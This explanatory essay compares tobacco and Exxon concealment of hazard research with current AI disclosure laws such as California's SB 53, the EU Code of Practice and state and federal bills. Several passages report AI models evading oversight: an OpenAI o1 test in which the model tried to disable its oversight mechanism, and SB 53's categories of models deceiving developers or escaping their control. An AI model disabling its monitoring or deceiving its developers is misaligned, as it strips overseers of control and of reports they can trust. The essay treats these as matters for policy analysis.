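# Would Today's AI Transparency and Whistleblower Rules Stop Tobacco-Style Concealment of Hazard Research?

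## How tobacco and oil companies kept hazard research from the public

Hazard research is a company's own study of the harm its product does or could do. In the second half of the twentieth century, American cigarette makers and the oil company Exxon did such research and told the public things that their own scientists' findings contradicted. Outsiders learned the extent of the contradiction only decades later, from internal papers revealed by leaks, lawsuits and journalism. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now study the hazards of their products too, and governments have begun to write rules about what those companies must disclose.

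Four kinds of rules are at issue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, and protects some employees who raise concerns. Providers of general-purpose AI can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Other American states, including New York, have since passed their own laws for frontier developers. Developers also let government institutes in the United States and Britain evaluate their models under voluntary testing agreements.

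Whether any of this is enough depends on what made the earlier concealment possible.

### Cigarettes

Evidence against smoking was in print before the industry's campaign began. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, connected smoking with lung cancer as early as 1939, and that an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society finding that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. By then the companies could not keep the link secret, so they set out to make it look unsettled.

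By the standard account, the campaign began in December 1953, when the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. In it they said there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer, claimed to put people's health above every other business consideration, and promised to pay for research into the question.

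To carry out the promise, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes its purpose as amplifying the sceptics: the companies paid for science that kept a controversy going and so reassured smokers. Bommasani and colleagues quote one tobacco executive as saying, "Doubt is our product". The method had a precedent in the research foundation that sugar producers set up in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. None of this required anybody to falsify a result, because a call for more research is hard to object to and the question looks open while the research goes on.

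Meanwhile, from the 1960s at the latest, the companies also ran animal studies to find the chemicals in smoke that cause cancer, hoping to remove them and sell a safe cigarette. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, an analysis of documents released through litigation, traces how this work grew at Philip Morris. In the late 1970s the company's scientists tested additives such as cocoa and glycerol by making mice inhale smoke and by painting the skin of others. By the 1980s they were routinely analysing the chemistry of smoke, testing whether it caused mutations in cells, and running toxicology studies on live rodents. They refined these techniques at the Institut für Biologische Forschung (INBIFO) in Germany and at a contract research centre in Belgium.

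*There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* describes a rat experiment that compared mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws in, with sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end and which everyone else in the room breathes. Rats that breathed mainstream smoke were exhausted after the day's exposure but had recovered by the next morning, when the sidestream rats still had shaggy fur and wheezed. The experimenters concluded that it would take three times the quantity of particles to get similar reactions from mainstream smoke. Thomas Osdene, chief scientist at Philip Morris, received this evidence about a risk to nonsmokers in a letter from Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor of environmental medicine, discussing the results. From the 1980s, Philip Morris paid Rylander $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation.

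In July 1963, six months before the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that selling it was the company's business. Lawyers also had a large part in deciding what happened to research. Brown and Williamson's papers show company lawyers reviewing scientific reports from the British parent firm's laboratories and discussing how to route them so that the company could later claim attorney–client privilege and keep them out of court. At Philip Morris, according to the Project MIX analysis, outside lawyers commissioned a report on additives in March 1994 from six toxicologists, who concluded that the ingredients were not hazardous under the conditions of use. The public first saw a list of the 599 ingredients in American cigarettes that August.

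The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies onto its Tobacco Working Group, which was planning a less hazardous cigarette, because it assumed that they wanted safer products and because they had expertise it lacked. Officials believed that the companies would collaborate if approached positively. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. The document shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, but promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with ministers and access to them. One document about marketing codes is weak evidence about voluntary schemes in general, but it does show that a firm can sign up to a voluntary code for reasons unrelated to the code's purpose.

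The public gained access to tobacco companies' internal documents in the 1990s. In 1994, journalists, Congress and a university researcher received copies of Brown and Williamson papers that a paralegal had taken, and the first academic study of such documents appeared in 1995. Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release far more. The litigation ended in 1998 with the Master Settlement Agreement between the four largest companies and 52 state and territorial attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues report that the agreement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

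Leaks have remained a source of evidence since then. In *Keep it a secret*, Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024) examined 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, dating from 2012 to 2020, when the company was advertising its "transparent science". They argue that the company continues to exploit science for profit.

### Exxon

The oil record became public in 2015, when journalists published internal Exxon memos about global warming, which the company had studied since the late 1970s. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. A 1982 internal briefing, marked proprietary and for authorised company use only, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.3 to 3.1 °C and included a graph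 of projected warming. The wider industry had such research too. Bommasani and colleagues point to a 1968 report on melting ice caps and rising seas that the American Petroleum Institute had commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute.

To judge how good Exxon's science was, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every temperature projection they could find that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academics, and the other four came from third parties.

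They scored each projection against the warming that followed, in two ways. The simpler way is to fit a straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the observed ones, and to compare the slopes in degrees per decade. This is a little unfair to a modeller who understood the climate but guessed wrongly how much coal and oil people would burn. So the second measure looks at warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and scales the answer to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

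implied transient climate response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. On either measure a projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections passed on the first measure (63%) and 12 on the second (75%). Some papers contained high, low and central scenarios, and if each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 passed on the first measure (83%) and 9 of 12 on the second (75%). The much-repeated range of 63 to 83% is therefore the share of projections that were consistent with later warming, under different ways of counting. Bommasani and colleagues described modelling "with 63%-83% accuracy", a different claim that the scoring does not support.

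A projection with wide error bars also passes more easily, and both of the datasets that failed on the first measure had no error bars. A separate skill score measures closeness by comparing a projection's error with the error from assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast no better than that assumption scores zero. The models that company scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 score between 38% and 66% on the first.

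Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19 °C. Exxon knew about as much as university scientists did. It had no secret discovery to hide, and it hid much less than its reputation suggests. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, answers its critics with a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) accept most of this defence, concluding that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it.

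"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)", a 2017 paper by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, argues that the company told the general public something different from what it wrote in research papers and internal documents. Supran and Oreskes coded 187 documents for whether they acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. They compared four groups: internal documents, peer-reviewed papers, other technical and industry publications, and "advertorials", the paid opinion pieces that Mobil and then ExxonMobil ran in *The New York Times*. Many documents took no position. Among those that did, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 12% of the advertorials. Another 81% of the advertorials expressed doubt.

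The scientific papers and the advertorials had different audiences as well as different messages. Half of the papers had 21 citations or fewer, and collecting them all required the Harvard and MIT libraries plus international loans. The advertorials had millions of readers and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, a discounted price. One of them, in 2000, reproduced a chart of sea-surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea as though it applied to the whole planet. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this "very misleading".

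ExxonMobil's chief executives did the same in person. In 2015 Rex Tillerson said that the models were not good enough to predict how the climate would differ at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide rather than 450. Supran and colleagues read the difference from Exxon's 1982 graph as another 1.3 °C of warming. The public affairs strategy in a 1988 internal memo was to "emphasize the uncertainty".

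The 80% figure for internal documents depends on a judgement about when doubt was still reasonable. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents written up to 1990, and doubts about its human cause in those written up to 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel settled each point. Without this allowance, 61% of the internal documents that took a position mixed acknowledgement with doubt, and only 17% plainly acknowledged human-caused warming. The internal documents, most of which date from before 1990, were more hesitant than they appear from the 80% figure.

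ExxonMobil also objected that the study conflated two companies, since the advertorials before 1999 were Mobil's and the internal memos were largely Exxon's. One of its vice presidents published a critique in the same journal, *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Swarup, 2020). In an addendum that year, Supran and Oreskes replied that Mobil had done mainstream climate research while running advertisements against it, that Exxon had also spread doubt, and that the merged company continued to do so. They also searched a much larger set of 1,448 advertisements. The share expressing doubt was lower in this set, at 72% for the original study's years, 1989 to 2004, and 51% for the whole span from 1972 to 2009.

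Two of the three scholars behind the 2023 scoring disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents are public and anyone can repeat the scoring. Even with all these caveats, a large gap remains between the company's papers and its advertisements. A duty to publish research would not have closed that gap, because the company had published much of its research and deceived the public by contradicting it.

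### Why the law did not reach the cigarette makers

By the 1970s American law required many manufacturers, but not cigarette makers, to tell a regulator about hazards. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires chemical companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency when they learn that a substance presents a substantial risk, but its definition of "chemical substance" excludes tobacco and tobacco products. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 likewise excludes them from its definition of "consumer product."

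The only remaining regulator was the Food and Drug Administration, which claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Congress granted it in 2009. So in 1980, a company had to report a new hazard it found in an industrial solvent but not one it found in cigarette smoke.

These exemptions explain why the secrecy lasted but not why it began, because neither the chemicals law nor the product safety law existed in 1954. The industry also fought hard when states tried to fill the gap. When Massachusetts proposed making cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked against the proposal through trade associations and other businesses so that the opposition would look local and broad. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that the company even polled the public to find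 out which other industries would be its most useful allies.

Hazard research could have been handled differently, as it is for pesticides. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators evaluate a pesticide's safety from comprehensive toxicity studies and can reassess it when the science changes.

### Five conditions

Five circumstances recur in this record, and together they let the companies hide their research findings or publicly contradict them without being caught.

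1. The companies had no duty to report findings. Philip Morris could learn what sidestream smoke did to rats, and Brown and Williamson's general counsel could call nicotine addictive, without either firm owing a regulator a letter about it.

2. Each company controlled who saw the research. Philip Morris placed sensitive work in Germany and Belgium, Brown and Williamson's lawyers looked for ways to make reports privileged, and Exxon restricted its 1982 briefing to authorised readers.

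3. The companies could silence insiders. Philip Morris used a confidentiality agreement to keep its researcher Victor DeNoble from publishing on nicotine, and Brown and Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, when he spoke out.

4. Outsiders had no access. University doctors could count deaths among smokers, but they could not walk into INBIFO and read the inhalation studies, and officials who worked with the industry depended on what it chose to share.

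5. False public statements cost little. The industry's great reckoning, the settlement of 1998, came 44 years after the Frank Statement. ExxonMobil's executives were still disparaging climate models in 2015, more than thirty years after their own scientists had produced good ones.

The tobacco history supports every item on the list. Exxon's history supports the first and last items well but the others poorly, because its scientists published under their own names with academic co-authors, and any university with a computer could build a climate model without Exxon's permission. The oil case alone would give reason to worry mainly about false statements and hardly at all about secret laboratories.

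AI seems closer to tobacco in this respect. Bommasani and colleagues observe that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders can study a model that is on sale, much as doctors could study smokers, but they can't study one that a company is still testing internally unless the company gives them access.

A rule may remove one of these conditions and leave the others in place. For example, a company with a duty to publish can still withhold research if it decides what counts as a finding, and whistleblower protection does little for employees who never saw the study. The following sections therefore check each AI rule against each of the five conditions.

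### How California used the two histories

Policy work on AI has already drawn comparisons with these older industries. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help California decide how to govern generative AI. The report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote under their direction came out in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It took no position on any particular bill, but it argued that policymakers need not wait for harm to occur before they act, and that historical cases are one kind of evidence they can use in the meantime.

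The report uses tobacco to argue for transparency. Tobacco companies knew more about the risks of smoking than anyone else but kept their research opaque, so regulators settled for weak measures and smokers made choices without knowing the risks. The facts came out through litigation after decades of disease, and the companies also paid heavily. The report concludes that AI developers should open their internal risk assessments to policymakers and outside experts. It adds that disclosure alone would not have been enough, because the tobacco companies distorted public understanding even of evidence that was freely available.

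The report uses the oil industry as its case for independent checking. According to the report, governments would have had the evidence to act sooner if third parties had assessed the risk. This is the weaker of the two arguments because, as the report acknowledges, third parties *had* assessed the risk, and their projections agreed with Exxon's. The public did not know that Exxon's own scientists agreed with the critics the company was disparaging. An outside audit of Exxon's models would have helped mainly by making that agreement public.

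Tobacco and oil are also a biased sample, because they are famous for deceptions that were exposed when the documents came out. Companies that studied a hazard and reported it promptly leave no such archive, so nobody can tell from these two cases how often firms in the same position behave badly. The report adds three shorter examples in which regulation and industry coexisted well enough (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), but none of them is about how a company treated its own hazard research.

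Much of this report's evidence about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from documents that the developers published. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed in the system card for its o1 model (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's capabilities, tests and risks) that in one test the model tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time. Cigarette companies in the 1960s, by contrast, did not publicize their mouse studies. But Exxon published research too, and readers of the system card cannot tell what OpenAI left out of it.

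Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to suggest that AI development follows the same path or answers to the same incentives as tobacco and oil, or that AI companies share the older firms' motives. The five conditions do not depend on a shared motive. A developer might withhold a worrying result because a rival is about to launch, because its lawyers are nervous, or because its researchers honestly disagree about what the result means, and the same circumstances would make it easy in each case. The report noted that many American AI companies had spoken of the need for transparency and had published frameworks naming the thresholds at which they would take concrete safety measures, but it left open whether the companies would be held to those frameworks.

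## What the law now makes AI developers disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal, at least on paper, for a large AI developer to disregard the safety framework it publishes. It is less clear whether the developer must also disclose what its researchers find, which depends heavily on how the act defines its terms.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Nearly all the important duties apply only to large developers. Developers send the reports they don't have to publish to the California Office of Emergency Services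 (OES).

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model has to do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
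- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

The words "in a single incident" exclude harms that build up across many separate cases. Cigarettes kill users one at a time over decades, so lung cancer would not have met SB 53's definition however many people died of it. A chatbot that slowly worsened the mental health of a million users would not meet it either, and the law would let its developer keep any research on that harm private.

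### What the public sees

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerously capable, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The act sets no standard for any of the ten. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final vote, developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

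The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can lawfully weaken its standards but has to do so publicly. These rules give a false promise heavier consequences than it had when the cigarette companies issued their Frank Statement. They do little to stop a company from hiding its findings, because a framework describes how the company looks for hazards, not what it finds.

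Developers disclose findings in the transparency report, which they must publish before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer has to include very little: a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

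The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to publish hazard research. It weakens two of the five conditions for concealment, the lack of any duty to report and the company's control over who sees the results. But it covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that the company itself writes. Brown and Williamson's lawyers needed attorney–client privilege to hide an awkward study, whereas a developer's lawyers might be able to withhold one just by deciding that it was not a framework assessment. Withholding it would be risky, because a summary that leaves out the worst result may be misleading, which the act also forbids.

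The duty also applies only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outside testers access doesn't count as deployment. A company that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it.

### What only the state sees

For those internal models, the act instead requires large developers to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell OES about.

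Very few people will read these summaries, because OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from the state's public records law. OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. The act also gives OES no power to demand the assessment behind a summary. The summaries therefore improve outside access only slightly. A comparable rule for tobacco would have had Philip Morris send the state a few paragraphs each quarter about its rat experiments.

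Incident reports bind every frontier developer, large or small. The company has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell OES. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

- tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
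- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception therefore counts even if it harms no one, but the act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. When OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in a test, that would almost certainly not have counted, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

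If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be the police or a public safety agency instead of OES. Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and combines the incidents, so readers will learn roughly what kinds of things went wrong but not at which companies. The law therefore requires AI companies to report incidents, which tobacco companies did not have to do, but the reports go to officials and mostly after somebody has been harmed.

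### False statements, redactions and fines

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not protected.

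This clause comes closest in the act to addressing the problem of ExxonMobil's advertisements. It applies to what executives tell newspapers as well as to formal filings, but it does not cover a company that says nothing. Enforcing it is harder, because the Attorney General would have to show what the company knew at the time, and much of that evidence is in files that outsiders have no right to read.

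When a developer publishes its framework or transparency report, it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The act does not require the developer to send the full version to anyone, so the company keeps control over its research, though a court could later obtain it.

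A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest company in that class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the act but owe no fine under it.

### Dangers that are not yet incidents

The Legislature noted, among its reasons for passing the law, that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that access to information about what the models can do would improve public trust. The law's operative clauses don't require companies to hand over that research.

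Suppose researchers at a large developer find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no critical safety incident and neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline applies. If the company releases the model, a summary of the result should appear in the transparency report. If it uses the model internally and has assessed that use, a summary should reach OES within the quarter. But if it shelves the model, or classifies the study as exploratory work outside its framework, it doesn't have to disclose the finding to anyone, and the next company to train a similar model would have to discover the danger itself.

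The Toxic Substances Control Act is stricter with chemical manufacturers, who must report information about a hazard when they obtain it, while SB 53 mostly requires AI developers to report only after an injury. Yet SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" even when their employer has no duty to report it.

### What the Legislature cut

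SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, was much more demanding. It would have required developers to retain outside auditors, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of safety records. Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also commissioned the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote.

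Amendments then narrowed SB 53 too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes, most of which were made on 5 September 2025, to opponents' concerns. The amendments replaced a requirement that developers publish their assessments of internal models with one that they send confidential summaries to OES. They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

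The cuts removed independent audits and public disclosure of internal assessments, the two provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's account of a model it had not released. The committee's analysis records that both were removed and, a few pages later, cites the tobacco industry's concealment as the reason for the transparency reports.

### The European rules

European law requires developers to disclose more to officials than California's does, but less to the public. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk covers serious foreseeable effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, even if they don't result from a single incident. Providers must evaluate these models, including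 by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice specifies documents and deadlines for these general duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and then a Model Report for each model. The company normally gives the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. The report sets out which risks the company identified, how it tested for them, what it found, what safeguards it added and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the company later has grounds to think this justification no longer holds, it must update the report. A worrying study can therefore trigger a disclosure before anyone is hurt, which SB 53's incident rule does not provide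 for. When an incident does occur, the Code gives the company 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office, not to the public. They publish summaries only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive material.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. These powers address company control and the lack of outside access far more directly than anything in SB 53, because an official who distrusts a summary can request the underlying material. But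 a Model Report is required only if a company puts the model on the European market, so a model kept inside a Californian laboratory does not need one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show its compliance some other way.

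### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles it but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before the act became final.

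Illinois legislators passed their own bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028, a requirement that California removed from its own legislation.

California has since passed two laws, in September 2026, that regulate those who check AI systems, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, who from 2029 must meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 has the state write rules for "independent verification organizations" that check AI systems against laws and standards. As WilmerHale describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or verification organization.

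| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials see | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each deployed model | Incident reports (15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk); quarterly summaries on internal use | Not required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework; Model Reports; incident reports (2 to 15 days); anything the Commission demands | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models |
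| New York RAISE Act | Framework | Incident reports (72 hours) | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework | Incident reports | Required from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No new duty on developers | No new duty on developers | Standards for auditors, from 2029 under AB 1405 |

### What the industry objects to

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected to SB 53 in a joint letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter alongside one from Anthropic supporting the bill.

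The trade groups argued that the law should exempt trade secrets and other confidential material from disclosure instead of making companies justify each redaction. A tobacco case gives this argument some weight. Massachusetts eventually passed the cigarette ingredient law that Philip Morris had lobbied against, but in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down its disclosure requirement in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* because it took the companies' trade secrets without compensation. Courts might also strike down a law that forced AI developers to publish everything. SB 53's redaction clause makes such a challenge much harder, but it lets the company make the initial decision about what counts as a secret.

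The trade groups' security objection was that OES would become a target, because criminals and foreign governments would be interested in a file of summaries describing how the most capable models might cause catastrophes. The groups warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could leave people less safe. The worry is reasonable for details such as a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, but much weaker for the general finding that a model has a dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues drew this distinction in a passage the groups quoted, saying that companies can publish general information about risks but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, first to whoever can fix them.

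The groups also complained that SB 53 regulates companies by size rather than risk, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. This complaint is reasonable, because the act requires little of frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. Their complaint that a company may not have the facts by the 15-day deadline is less persuasive, because the act lets the company file an amended report later.

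Anthropic argued in its letter that the law would mostly formalise what the leading companies already did, and that without it, competition might push them to disclose less. That argument has some force, because a company that publishes a frightening result while its rivals publish nothing looks more dangerous than they do. Requiring all of them to disclose reduces this disadvantage.

Lately the industry has focused more on the patchwork of state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA also estimated that federal preemption, a national law overriding state ones, would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made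 the case for preemption in December, citing age verification as an example of conflicting laws because some states demand proof of a user's age and restrict the data that would supply it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Frontier safety laws conflict much less. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework could probably serve several states. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could set a single standard by matching the strongest state protections.

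### Preemption, in 1965 and now

When Congress sets a weak standard, it can also block stronger ones, as it did with cigarettes. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn of death from cancer and other diseases. Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on every pack, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement there. For several years the Act also barred them from requiring warnings in advertisements. A 1970 law strengthened the label slightly and barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising.

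The federal label thus became the most warning that companies could be required to give, as well as the least. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the later law blocked claims that cigarette advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied or had conspired to hide the facts. Neither law gave anyone access to the companies' research.

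After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Trump administration began trying to override those laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration finds "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, as the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and SB 53 remains in force.

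White House pressure has still had an effect. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds and would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the senate after passing a house committee without dissent.

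Only Congress can preempt SB 53, as it preempted state rules on cigarette warnings in 1965. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful on balance as written because it overrode so much state law (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*). A critic wrote in the Washington Examiner that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), a description that also largely fits the 1965 law.

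In July the pair introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" covers a law already in force, but Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalized.

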